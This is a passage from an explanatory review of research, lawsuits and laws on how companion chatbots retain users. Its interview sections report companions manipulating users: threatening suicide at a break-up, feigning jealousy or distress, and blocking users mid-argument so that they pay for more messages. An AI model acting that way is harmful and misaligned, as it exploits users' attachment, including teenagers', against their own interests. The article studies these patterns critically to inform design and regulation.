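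Another Character.AI user had a companion that insulted her and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to break up with it, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another such relationship. Someone else had based the character on a possessive, mentally ill man in a novel she hadn't read. The threat may have been faithful role-play, but that doesn't excuse the app for letting her begin the relationship without knowing what the character was like.

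A third woman's companion would act angry and block her during arguments, and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay. The app earned money from these arguments, although any absorbing conversation would also have used up her free messages.

Chen and Hiniker call such features Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns, which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. The definition includes some older tricks, such as a website that makes people click "No, I don't like saving money" to decline an offer. It excludes emotional design that doesn't lead users to act against their own interests. The jealous notifications fit the definition well, but a follow-up question fits only if it keeps someone talking when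 she would rather stop.

The researchers go further when they write that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but their study, like the farewell audit, can't show whether a company intended this. Their recommendations, which apply either way, are that a companion should accept a break-up gracefully, match the level of intimacy the user shows, and stop ending every turn with a question.

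### Companions that appear to need care

The ChatGPT user who received the friendly send-off had a less comfortable exchange another time. He said he was tired of studying and asked how his companion was. It replied that his tiredness had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his fatigue to the chatbot's supposed fears.

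Another participant's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved it and would not accept her answers. She suspected that its unprompted messages were partly "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". She still felt responsible for it, and came to think that it might need company more than she did, since it could feel alive only when she talked to it.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, a 2025 framework paper, lists "high attachment anxiety" as one of four traits that could harm users, though it describes its account of causes and effects as speculative. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas proposes a more specific mechanism called "caregiving-system capture," in which a companion that seems hurt by a goodbye draws on both the user's attachment to it and her urge to care for it, and both make it harder for her to leave.

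The evidence for the attachment half of this argument is better than the evidence for the caregiving half. Replika users in one study rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. For caregiving, De Freitas relies mainly on his farewell experiments, in which guilt played no detectable part. The interviews make it plausible that appeals for care work better on people who are already attached, as he predicts, but testing this would require an experiment that varies how attached people are.

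If he is right, companies could keep the features that comfort people, such as midnight availability and memory of a bad day, and remove the simulated distress, such as a chatbot's claim that it suffers when the user goes to sleep.

### Why teenagers find it hard to stop

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* examines teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots using a much larger collection of accounts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms suggesting attachment, distress or overuse. A language model then selected posts that a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written and extracted relevant quotations, yielding 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped the quotations by topic, and two researchers organized them into seven themes. The software couldn't place 38% of the quotations in any topic.

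Nobody verified the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's "teenager" labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts. The researchers paraphrased the posts they published so that readers couldn't trace the writers.

The researchers identify three features that make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship. It responds to what the user has just said, it seems to share a past with them, and it appears to be someone in particular. Each gives the user a different reason to stay. An immediate, fitting reply can make the companion easier to approach than a friend who may be busy or disagree. One writer kept choosing the chatbot over preparing for upcoming exams. Memory makes the companion difficult to replace. Some users copied old conversations to new accounts, but one said that a character recreated on another service wouldn't feel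 like the same companion. The chatbot's apparent feelings can make the user feel guilty for leaving. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real", in the researchers' paraphrase.

Namvarpour and colleagues apply four design principles, which they call CARE:

- Comprehensive Needs: adapt to what different users want from the companion, including what they want it to remember.
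- Attachment-awareness: don't use attentive replies or memories to make people dependent.
- Respectful Empathy: be warm while remaining honest that the companion is a machine.
- Ease of Exit: let conversations end naturally, and let users pause, delete or transfer the relationship without guilt.

They suggest enforcing these principles with software around the language model that could check a reply for simulated jealousy before the user sees it. This is more practical than relying on the model to always follow the principles, but they haven't built or tested such a system for companion chatbots.

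### What users valued

Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought their relationship with the chatbot had been good for them overall. A Replika user called hers "a trial run". Her companion had told her she was funny and should talk to people, and she credited it with helping her make friends at college. A woman with depression and anxiety said her companion's nudges helped her take her medication more reliably. A man with autism used Kindroid to calm down between therapy sessions. Another man stopped both his medication and his therapy because he felt so much better, which he counted as a benefit. We can't tell from his account whether stopping was a good decision or a dangerous one.

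Some users stopped using their companion once they no longer needed it. An 18-year-old who had wanted comfort during his exams lost interest after them, and a woman recovering from a break-up deleted the app about two months later. But Chen and Hiniker also report that five of the seven people who broke up with their companion later returned. One said that being without it "feels like taking drugs". Another, who was actively trying to break away, called the relationship an addiction but said it had made her more patient.

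Users' reasons for wanting to quit also need careful interpretation. One man said he couldn't stop using Kindroid and hated lying about it, but he was hiding it from artist friends who disapproved of AI. His shame doesn't by itself show that he thought the app was bad for him. The woman who put her phone in a drawer to study had a clearer self-control problem, and she wanted help managing her use.

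Some users wanted their chatbots to pursue them more. The woman whose companion blocked her during quarrels once told it angrily that she was going to bed. It simply said goodnight, which was an ideal reply by the standard of the farewell audit but upset her even more. For three or four days, DeepSeek turned down an 18-year-old woman's declarations of love and told her to love someone in the real world. She found this painful and persisted until it agreed to be her partner.

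The teenagers' posts describe benefits too. One writer tried different pronouns in a chat and concluded that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practiced romantic conversations and gained the confidence to confess to a crush. Several objected to age restrictions that would remove comfort and creative writing along with sexual content, and some favored narrower limits. In a separate study of a chatbot called Day, one participant felt rushed by its questions but still hoped it would take more initiative in starting and ending conversations.

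### From individual accounts to wider claims

One well-documented exchange shows that a chatbot can threaten suicide when a user leaves, but 16 participants are too few to show how often this happens. Even in a random sample of people who date chatbots, one case in 16 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 30%. Chen and Hiniker instead recruited through online communities and by contacting some people who had posted publicly about their relationships. People who have left their chatbots for good are less likely to be in those communities, so the finding that five of seven returned probably overstates how often people go back.

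*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), which recruited companion users on Reddit, acknowledges that its sample probably overrepresents people already invested in these systems. In the study of teenagers, about 44% of the Reddit posts mention guilt, stigma, trouble at school, excessive use or related problems, but the researchers had searched for words associated with such problems, so the figure is not a reliable measure of how common they are.

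Causes are just as hard to establish. Many of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to a chatbot when they were lonely, heartbroken or preparing for exams. Some would have felt better a few months later anyway, and others might have withdrawn from their friends even without an app. The researchers state that the effects they report are perceptions, which applies to the gains in confidence as well as the harm. Trials can measure changes in well-being more reliably.

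Complete chat logs correct some of these distortions. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released anonymized histories of ten people's relationships with a companion chatbot, containing 27,218 messages over periods of up to 120 days. Two of the ten relationships account for 73% of the messages. The average number of messages exchanged per day of use ranged from about 9 to about 133 across the relationships, so a single average would describe almost none of these users well.

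Users often tell interviewers that a companion's memory made them feel close to it, yet in the logs, only 3.4% of a random sample of users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread. These observations can both be true, because one remembered birthday may mean more to a user than a hundred ordinary exchanges. Researchers need users' own accounts to learn what such moments meant, because logs only show how often they occur.

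### When users learn the strategy

Yun and colleagues came close to testing whether people find it easier to resist a chatbot when they know why it keeps asking questions. They built a chatbot called Day for their study of 22 adults. Participants used it over an average of 25.6 days and chatted for about 3.4 hours in total, although the study required only 40 minutes. Day sometimes followed a "vertical" strategy of pursuing one subject in depth and at other times a "horizontal" one of acting bored and changing the subject. Half the participants said that it sometimes seemed to have its own agenda.

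In the final interview, participants reread their own chats and then saw excerpts from other people's. The researchers then revealed that Day had been working from a psychological profile of the participant, selected memories, advice on how to talk to them, and goals for the next conversation. One profile described deep-seated guilt, and Day's goals included finding the source of that guilt.

The disclosure changed how all 22 participants understood their conversations. One woman concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another participant compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. A man who approved of the strategies still preferred not to know about them, because he would spend the conversation looking for them. Half the group reconsidered moments when they had thought Day was learning from them. But 16 still credited Day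 with responding to them, and participants continued to say that it "wanted" depth.

This suggests that disclosure alone may not protect users. Participants had known from the start that Day was an AI system, and learning its specific goals did not stop them from treating it as a social partner. Chen and Hiniker's interviews offer similar evidence. Reminders that the companion was an AI hurt some users, who often experienced them as a break in the relationship rather than as useful information.

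Participants learned about Day's strategies only after the month of chatting, so the experiment couldn't test whether people who knew about them would have talked for less time or ignored more questions. The strategies also served research, and participants might have reacted more strongly if they had learned that a company chose the questions to sell more subscriptions.

Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design", which lets users look up a chatbot's current strategy and memories when they want to and change them immediately. Twelve participants wanted such controls, for example a way to tell Day not to dig so deep when they were tired. A user who already suspects that her companion's messages are a nudge from the company would find a setting that stops them more useful than another explanation.

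## Trials and surveys of companion use over weeks and months

Retention features that work increase the time people spend with a companion chatbot. If that time is good for them, a message that coaxes a user back may override her decision to leave and still benefit her. To find out whether time with a companion helps people, researchers have followed users for between a week and a year. Some studies assigned people an amount of chatting or a version of the chatbot, while others recorded how much people chose to chat. Most of the evidence of harm comes from use that people chose, and this evidence is the hardest to interpret.

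### Relief after a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week and rate their loneliness before and after each session. Across 2,198 sessions, loneliness fell by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop was significant on all seven days. Loneliness fell more than participants had expected.

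Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, which the researchers suspect is because people experienced the daily check-ins as a form of care. On most days the chatbot users were still less lonely after their session than the control group was, so the relief seems real, but it's much less clear that it builds up over time. The analysis also left out everyone who missed a day, and people who got nothing from the chatbot may have been the most likely to drop out.

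*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared a companion with word games in a longer trial, lasting three weeks. Participants spent at least ten minutes on their assigned activity on 6.6 days a week. The companion had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. However, the chatbot group had a stronger desire to connect with others, scoring 1.95 on this after one week, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar after two weeks. The conversations may have encouraged people to seek company, or left them wanting something the chatbot couldn't provide.

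### A chatbot or a fellow student

First-semester university students have often left their friends behind and not yet made new ones. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a trial in which psychologists randomly assigned 296 of them to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group wrote a single sentence about their day, another texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the third texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had instructed to listen actively, validate feelings and show care.

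Loneliness fell only among the students who texted each other. The drop was about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who texted the chatbot, Sam, ended the two weeks as lonely as those who had written one sentence a day. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, said in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the team had expected the chatbot to do about as well as a fellow student.

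Sam did worse than the human partners even though it showed more empathy and engagement in the chat logs, and students' negative moods lifted after they texted it. But the students expressed much less empathy toward Sam than toward each other, and the researchers think giving support may help make people less lonely. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party. A third of the students in human pairs swapped contact details when the trial ended, whereas very few people kept talking to Sam.

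The human partners had an advantage unrelated to being human, because they met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. The students also weren't very lonely to start with. The result matters most to someone who has another person to text. For a user who would otherwise spend the evening alone, the diary is the fairer comparison, and the chatbot did neither good nor harm compared with the diary.

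### Assigned minutes and chosen minutes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, which was more expressive in tone and wording. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

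Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes. The table shows the effects of the assigned conditions alongside how outcomes varied with the time participants chose to spend. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence from 1 to 5.

| | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
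|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of open-ended | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between the randomly assigned versions were tiny and mostly favored the more humanlike ones. Heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. The trial randomly assigned voices and topics but not amount of use, so its findings on heavy use are observational. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample, but every participant used a chatbot, so those changes could be due to the season as easily as to ChatGPT.

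The estimates for voice also hold daily time constant, even though the engaging voice itself increased daily time. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.4 minutes for people with text. The estimates therefore leave out any effect of those extra minutes. For judging retention design, comparing the two groups without this adjustment would be more useful because it would include that effect.

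Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. A small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An average over 981 volunteers, most of whom had never used a companion app, could easily hide effects on such a small group.

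### Wanting more and liking it less

Neuroscientists distinguish between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a user may open an app every night even though she enjoys the conversations less than she did a month ago. This is one way a self-control problem could develop.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this separation in a sample of 2,028 adults chosen to match the UK census. Kirk had earlier helped to formulate the worry about social reward hacking. To vary the chatbot's friendliness, the team used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The trait was relationship-seeking, which includes humor, simulated emotion,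 claims of lived experience, and signs of personal interest in the user. The team made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British policy debates, and gave some of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. The next table shows how far the warm versions differed from the cold ones over the month, in points on 100-point scales.

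| Participants' rating | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm versions' advantage in engagingness over the cold ones shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they grew fonder of the cold ones. A developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate the warm version's lasting advantage nearly threefold.

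Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same weeks, and faster with the warm versions. Growing attachment isn't a bad sign in itself, since the bond in a good marriage also deepens as the novelty fades. Unlike spouses in a good marriage, though, participants felt less understood over time, Kirk and colleagues found. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot even though it took extra time. The odds of doing so were about half as high among people in a parallel study who had talked to it only once.

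The researchers then checked whether each person's wanting and liking had risen or fallen. The largest group, 45%, wanted the chatbot more and liked it more. Another 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional. Based on the first estimate and the reported odds ratios, roughly 25% of people show the pattern with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one. So most of those who showed it with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one, and some may have given erratic ratings.

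Calling these measures "wanting" also requires a small assumption. The researchers fixed the number of conversations, so nobody could use the chatbot more than they liked. Instead, the researchers inferred wanting from sadness and stated intentions, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access.

The warm versions made no detectable difference to well-being. The effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out anything but a trivial benefit or harm at this dose. The effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero. People who talked about their feelings ended up slightly worse off emotionally (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only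 one conversation, the policy group had improved and the feelings group had stayed the same, so Kirk and colleagues described the feelings group's result as a missed opportunity. However, they had not randomized that comparison.

Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of +0.5, and people found the warmest version off-putting. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth was rising, with the typical 2025 model at about +0.28. If that trend has continued, ordinary training has moved newer models closer to the setting that people find hardest to give up, even if no company aimed for it.

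Participants in these trials talked to chatbots for relatively little time. Four weeks of weekday chats add up to between 100 and 200 minutes, and the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial talked for about 150. Character.AI's chief executive reported about 120 minutes a day per user, so trial participants talked roughly as much in a month as a typical user of that app does in a day or two. The trials therefore can't rule out much larger effects, good or bad, among people who talk for hours.

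### A year with Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and followed up about a year later, when 439 responded again. The researchers measured "interaction intensity" with seven questions about how many minutes a day people used the chatbots, how this fit into their routine, and how they felt about them, such as whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

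People who scored one standard deviation above average on intensity in the first survey scored, on average, 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later (standardized coefficient 0.43). They were also more likely to still be using the app. The 108 people who had stopped did not differ noticeably from the rest in whether they had come for companionship or how much they had confided. People seem to have stayed more because the app was part of their day than because of the intimacy of what they told it, although the intensity score includes regret at losing the chatbots and so partly measures attachment.

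The researchers propose that heavy use lowers well-being by displacing human company. In the follow-up survey, people with higher intensity spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two gives the size of this path:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person one standard deviation higher in intensity would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this path. Even if the path is entirely causal, the effect is very small for the average user.

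The timing of the measurements further weakens the causal reading. Use, human contact and well-being in this calculation were all measured in the second survey, although the paper's subtitle says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being. Use in the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later (−0.03). When the researchers checked their result by giving more weight to the earlier measure of use, the association shrank. This could mean that only recent use matters, or that people were using the app more because they were having a bad time.

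Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the survey platform, Prolific. Those who returned had been less happy and had used chatbots less at the outset than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but it can adjust only for differences they measured.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), an article by five of the same researchers in *Nature Human Behaviour*, examines self-disclosure more closely, using a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users and chat histories that 237 of them donated. People who named companionship as their main use reported lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48). The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or confided in it a great deal. Stanford (2026) summarized the finding as evidence that opening up to chatbots "made some people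 feel not better but worse", but a survey at one point in time cannot establish that causal claim.

These two studies shouldn't count as separate confirmations, because the panel's first wave and the article's sample very probably consist mostly of the same people. Both studies recruited American Character.AI users through Prolific, and their averages are almost identical, at 2.69 and 2.75 on the six-point scale for daily time, 4.50 and 4.57 for whether chatting is an everyday activity, and 4.97 and 5.01 for regret if the chatbots vanished.

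### When loneliness comes first

Lonely people have more reason than others to use a companion chatbot, and they would feel worse than others even if they didn't use one. Suppose that 300 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely and rate their well-being at 4 out of 7, while the other 700 rate theirs at 6. Suppose also that 40% of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with 10% of the rest, and that the app has no effect on anyone's well-being. In a survey, the 190 heavy users would average 4.7 and the 810 others 5.6, but switching off every retention feature would not make any of the heavy users happier.

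This problem especially affects findings about self-disclosure. The most revealing conversations in the *Nature Human Behaviour* data concerned abuse, bereavement, self-hatred and suicidal thoughts. People with these troubles have more to confide and lower well-being, regardless of what the chatbot says.

A second survey lets researchers adjust for how people felt in the first, but not for what changed in between. If a woman's marriage ends in March, she may be unhappier and using the app more often by September, and the panel data will show her use rising as her well-being fell. The same could happen within a month-long trial to anyone who chose to talk longer during a bad week.

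A 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, tried to determine whether loneliness leads people to chatbots or chatbot use makes people lonelier. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that lonelier people became more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and people who did so later became lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution, but it is plausible that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other. If they do, retention features would work best on the users they could harm most, because the loneliest users would be the easiest to bring back.

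Evidence on whether companion chatbots displace human contact is mixed. In experiments described in PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy*, participants imagined a relationship with an emotionally intelligent chatbot, and those who felt closer to it wanted less contact with others offline. In the word-game trial, people who actually used a chatbot for weeks wanted more contact, at least for the first two weeks. Time with a companion may also replace television or scrolling, which surveys that measure only time with the chatbot and time with people won't detect.

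### The dispute over "addiction"

Some researchers think the heaviest use qualifies as addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, by Shen and colleagues, analyzes users' own descriptions of being hooked. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* lists the symptoms they found, including constant thoughts about a chatbot, failed attempts to quit and distress when it isn't available. The most common type was escapist role-play. The others were companionship and what the researchers call "epistemic rabbit holes".

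*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review from May 2026, reports that users felt grief, anger and a sense of loss when Replika removed erotic role-play, and compares this reaction to withdrawal. The comparison is weak, because people grieve the loss of what they value whether or not they are addicted to it, as when a friend moves abroad. Treuer and Incze (2026) go further in their viewpoint article, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*. Drawing on early clinical observations, they suggest that a behavioral addiction to chatbots could interact with a vulnerability to psychosis.

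The review of 12 studies that Dolan reported in December 2026 is the main statement of the other side. Writing in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo complains that researchers use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences. By their account, psychological attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore, and suffering when separated. Problematic use means losing control, letting a habit crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite real harm. A person who chats every night for reassurance may meet none of these conditions.

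Impram and Szabo's case is stronger on definitions than on facts. The 12 studies did not show addiction, but this doesn't mean that nobody is addicted. The set is not exhaustive, and the team had to reconstruct part of the work because the records of the original literature search had not survived. Still, their criticism of how addiction is defined applies to much of the field. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a broader review of problematic AI use, reports that researchers have adapted criteria from gaming, social media and internet use, and that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

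Scores for problematic use don't reliably identify unhappy people. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active companion chatbot users, sorted them into groups by their answers. The two groups with the highest scores for problematic use did not differ significantly on that measure. The researchers named one "Lonely Moderate Users" and the other "Fulfilled Dependent Users".

Kirk and colleagues' results don't look much like drug addiction either. Dependence on a drug usually deepens as the dose rises, but their warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. They think displacement, in which an unrewarding habit takes time from better ones, describes their findings more accurately. For most users, then, the evidence suggests self-control problems at most. Some people probably meet strict criteria for addiction, since they describe repeatedly failing to stop despite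 real harm to themselves. But researchers collect these accounts from people who already believe they are addicted, so the accounts can't show how many users are.

### The features nobody has tested for harm

No published trial appears to have compared well-being over time between users given notifications, streaks, daily rewards or clinging goodbyes and users not given them. The farewell experiments and the companies' live tests measured minutes and messages. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection*, a review by relationship scientists, warns that unlockable rewards and chatbots that seem to need daily attention may make users feel obliged to return. In the surveys it cites, problematic use was associated with longer sessions and greater loneliness, and signs of dependence were associated with a closer relationship to the chatbot. These associations do not isolate the effect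 of rewards or needy messages.

The engaging voice in the MIT and OpenAI trial comes closest to a test of retention design, since it lengthened conversations and the researchers tracked loneliness and dependence afterwards. Kirk and colleagues also varied memory, which makes real companion chatbots harder to leave. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it didn't. Yet memory made little difference to their attachment and none to their well-being. A month of short chats may create too little shared history for anyone to mind losing it, and the warm versions seemed to know people personally even without memory.

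## Lawsuits, laws and company limits on retention design

Companion app companies probably know more than any outside researcher about how their notifications and farewells affect users. Courts can force them to hand over internal tests and emails, so lawsuits could provide some of the evidence missing from published research. They have provided little so far, because the best-known cases against a companion maker settled before trial. Legislators have moved faster, and at least three US states have passed laws against particular retention features for minors.

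### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters. Garcia alleged that the company had made him dependent by having its chatbots pass as a real person, a psychotherapist and a lover. According to Rijo, a filing in a Texas case two months later listed smaller design choices, including hesitations such as "um" and "uh", pauses that imitate a person composing a message, and voices with humanlike intonation.

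Anyone who opens the app can check whether it has these features. No court decided the disputed claims that the company added them to create dependence and that the dependence harmed the children.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so her ruling is not a finding about what Character.AI did. Conway treated the app as a product, which can be legally defective, for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that point, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. Her distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to an age check or a notification schedule, but much harder to apply to a character that begs a user to stay, because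 the alleged defect then consists of words.

The case ended before anyone had to resolve this. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026, Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement is not an admission of liability, and it stopped a process that might have put the company's own tests of engagement before a jury.

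Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that OpenAI had given ChatGPT memory, simulated empathy and constant validation to keep users engaged, and that the chatbot had drawn their son away from his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Even if the parents are right, their case would be weak evidence about the business model of companion apps, because ChatGPT is a general assistant.

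### What juries have decided about social media

Social media companies have faced similar claims at trial. The Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) describes a plaintiff's claim that several platforms deliberately addicted and harmed children. Snap and TikTok settled in January 2026, shortly before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. In March a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent and awarded the plaintiff $6 million in total. That same week a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million.

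The Los Angeles plaintiff focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Streaks and notifications in a companion app closely resemble those features, so the verdict is a useful precedent for challenging them. It is less useful against chatbot messages that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. A company can't blame another user for words its own model wrote, but it can argue that a court would be punishing speech. The verdict also concerned one young woman's injuries and doesn't establish that the platforms are addictive for most people.

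Few internal documents about companion chatbots have become public, and some of those came from the New Mexico case as well. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Meta staff had pushed for a control that would let parents turn its chatbots off, and that managers refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of presenting a misleading selection of documents. The documents concern who was allowed to limit use, but contain no measurements of how longer use affected users.

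### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked about age limits, disclosures to users and parents, and the use of personal data.

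Honest and complete answers could settle several questions that outside researchers can't. For example, a company that had tested a notification schedule would have to explain whether it looked at anything besides return visits. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from these orders as of early December 2026. Its more recent inquiries concern matters other than companion design. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes demands about the risks of the most advanced models.

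Two other actions against Replika are not findings on retention. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, mentions a 67-page complaint to the FTC and a €5 million fine in Italy. The complaint is a request by advocacy groups for an investigation. The Italian data protection authority's finding concerned the company's legal basis for using personal data and its lack of age checks.

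### From reminders to rules on design

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 US states with chatbot laws as of June 2026. New York's took effect first, in November 2025. It covers systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. The law has no rule on rewards, notifications or farewells.

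The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, is similar. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier version would have gone much further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), a July analysis of the bill, describes a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". This duty would have protected adults as well as children, but it would also have covered much ordinary conversation, since even a follow-up question encourages a response. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, though it is unclear whether their opposition led to the duty's removal.

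Oregon and Washington adopted the idea in 2026, for minors only, in laws that take effect in January 2027. Oregon's is more precise about rewards. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires operators to prevent rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", whose purpose is to reinforce behavior or maximize time with the companion. The words "or otherwise" extend the rule to predictable rewards, such as Replika's surprise on the seventh consecutive day, which California's draft ban on unpredictable rewards would not have covered. But Oregon's rule depends on purpose, so a company could argue that its daily coins are only meant to be fun. Internal emails would then be important evidence of what the company intended.

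Washington's list is longer, with eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). They include prompting minors to return for companionship, praising them excessively to prolong use, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The first of these would cover many proactive messages.

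California returned to the subject with SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) regulates retention features more directly than any other US law described here. For users under 18, operators must by default:

- turn off push notifications
- turn off the chatbot's use of past conversations in new ones, with some exceptions
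- end a continuous session after one hour
- limit total chatting time to two hours a day

Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support.

The table compares these laws with those of China and the European Union.

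| Rule | Reminders and time limits | Limits on retention | Who is protected | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | AI notice at the start and every 3 hours | None | All users | Up to $15,000 a day |
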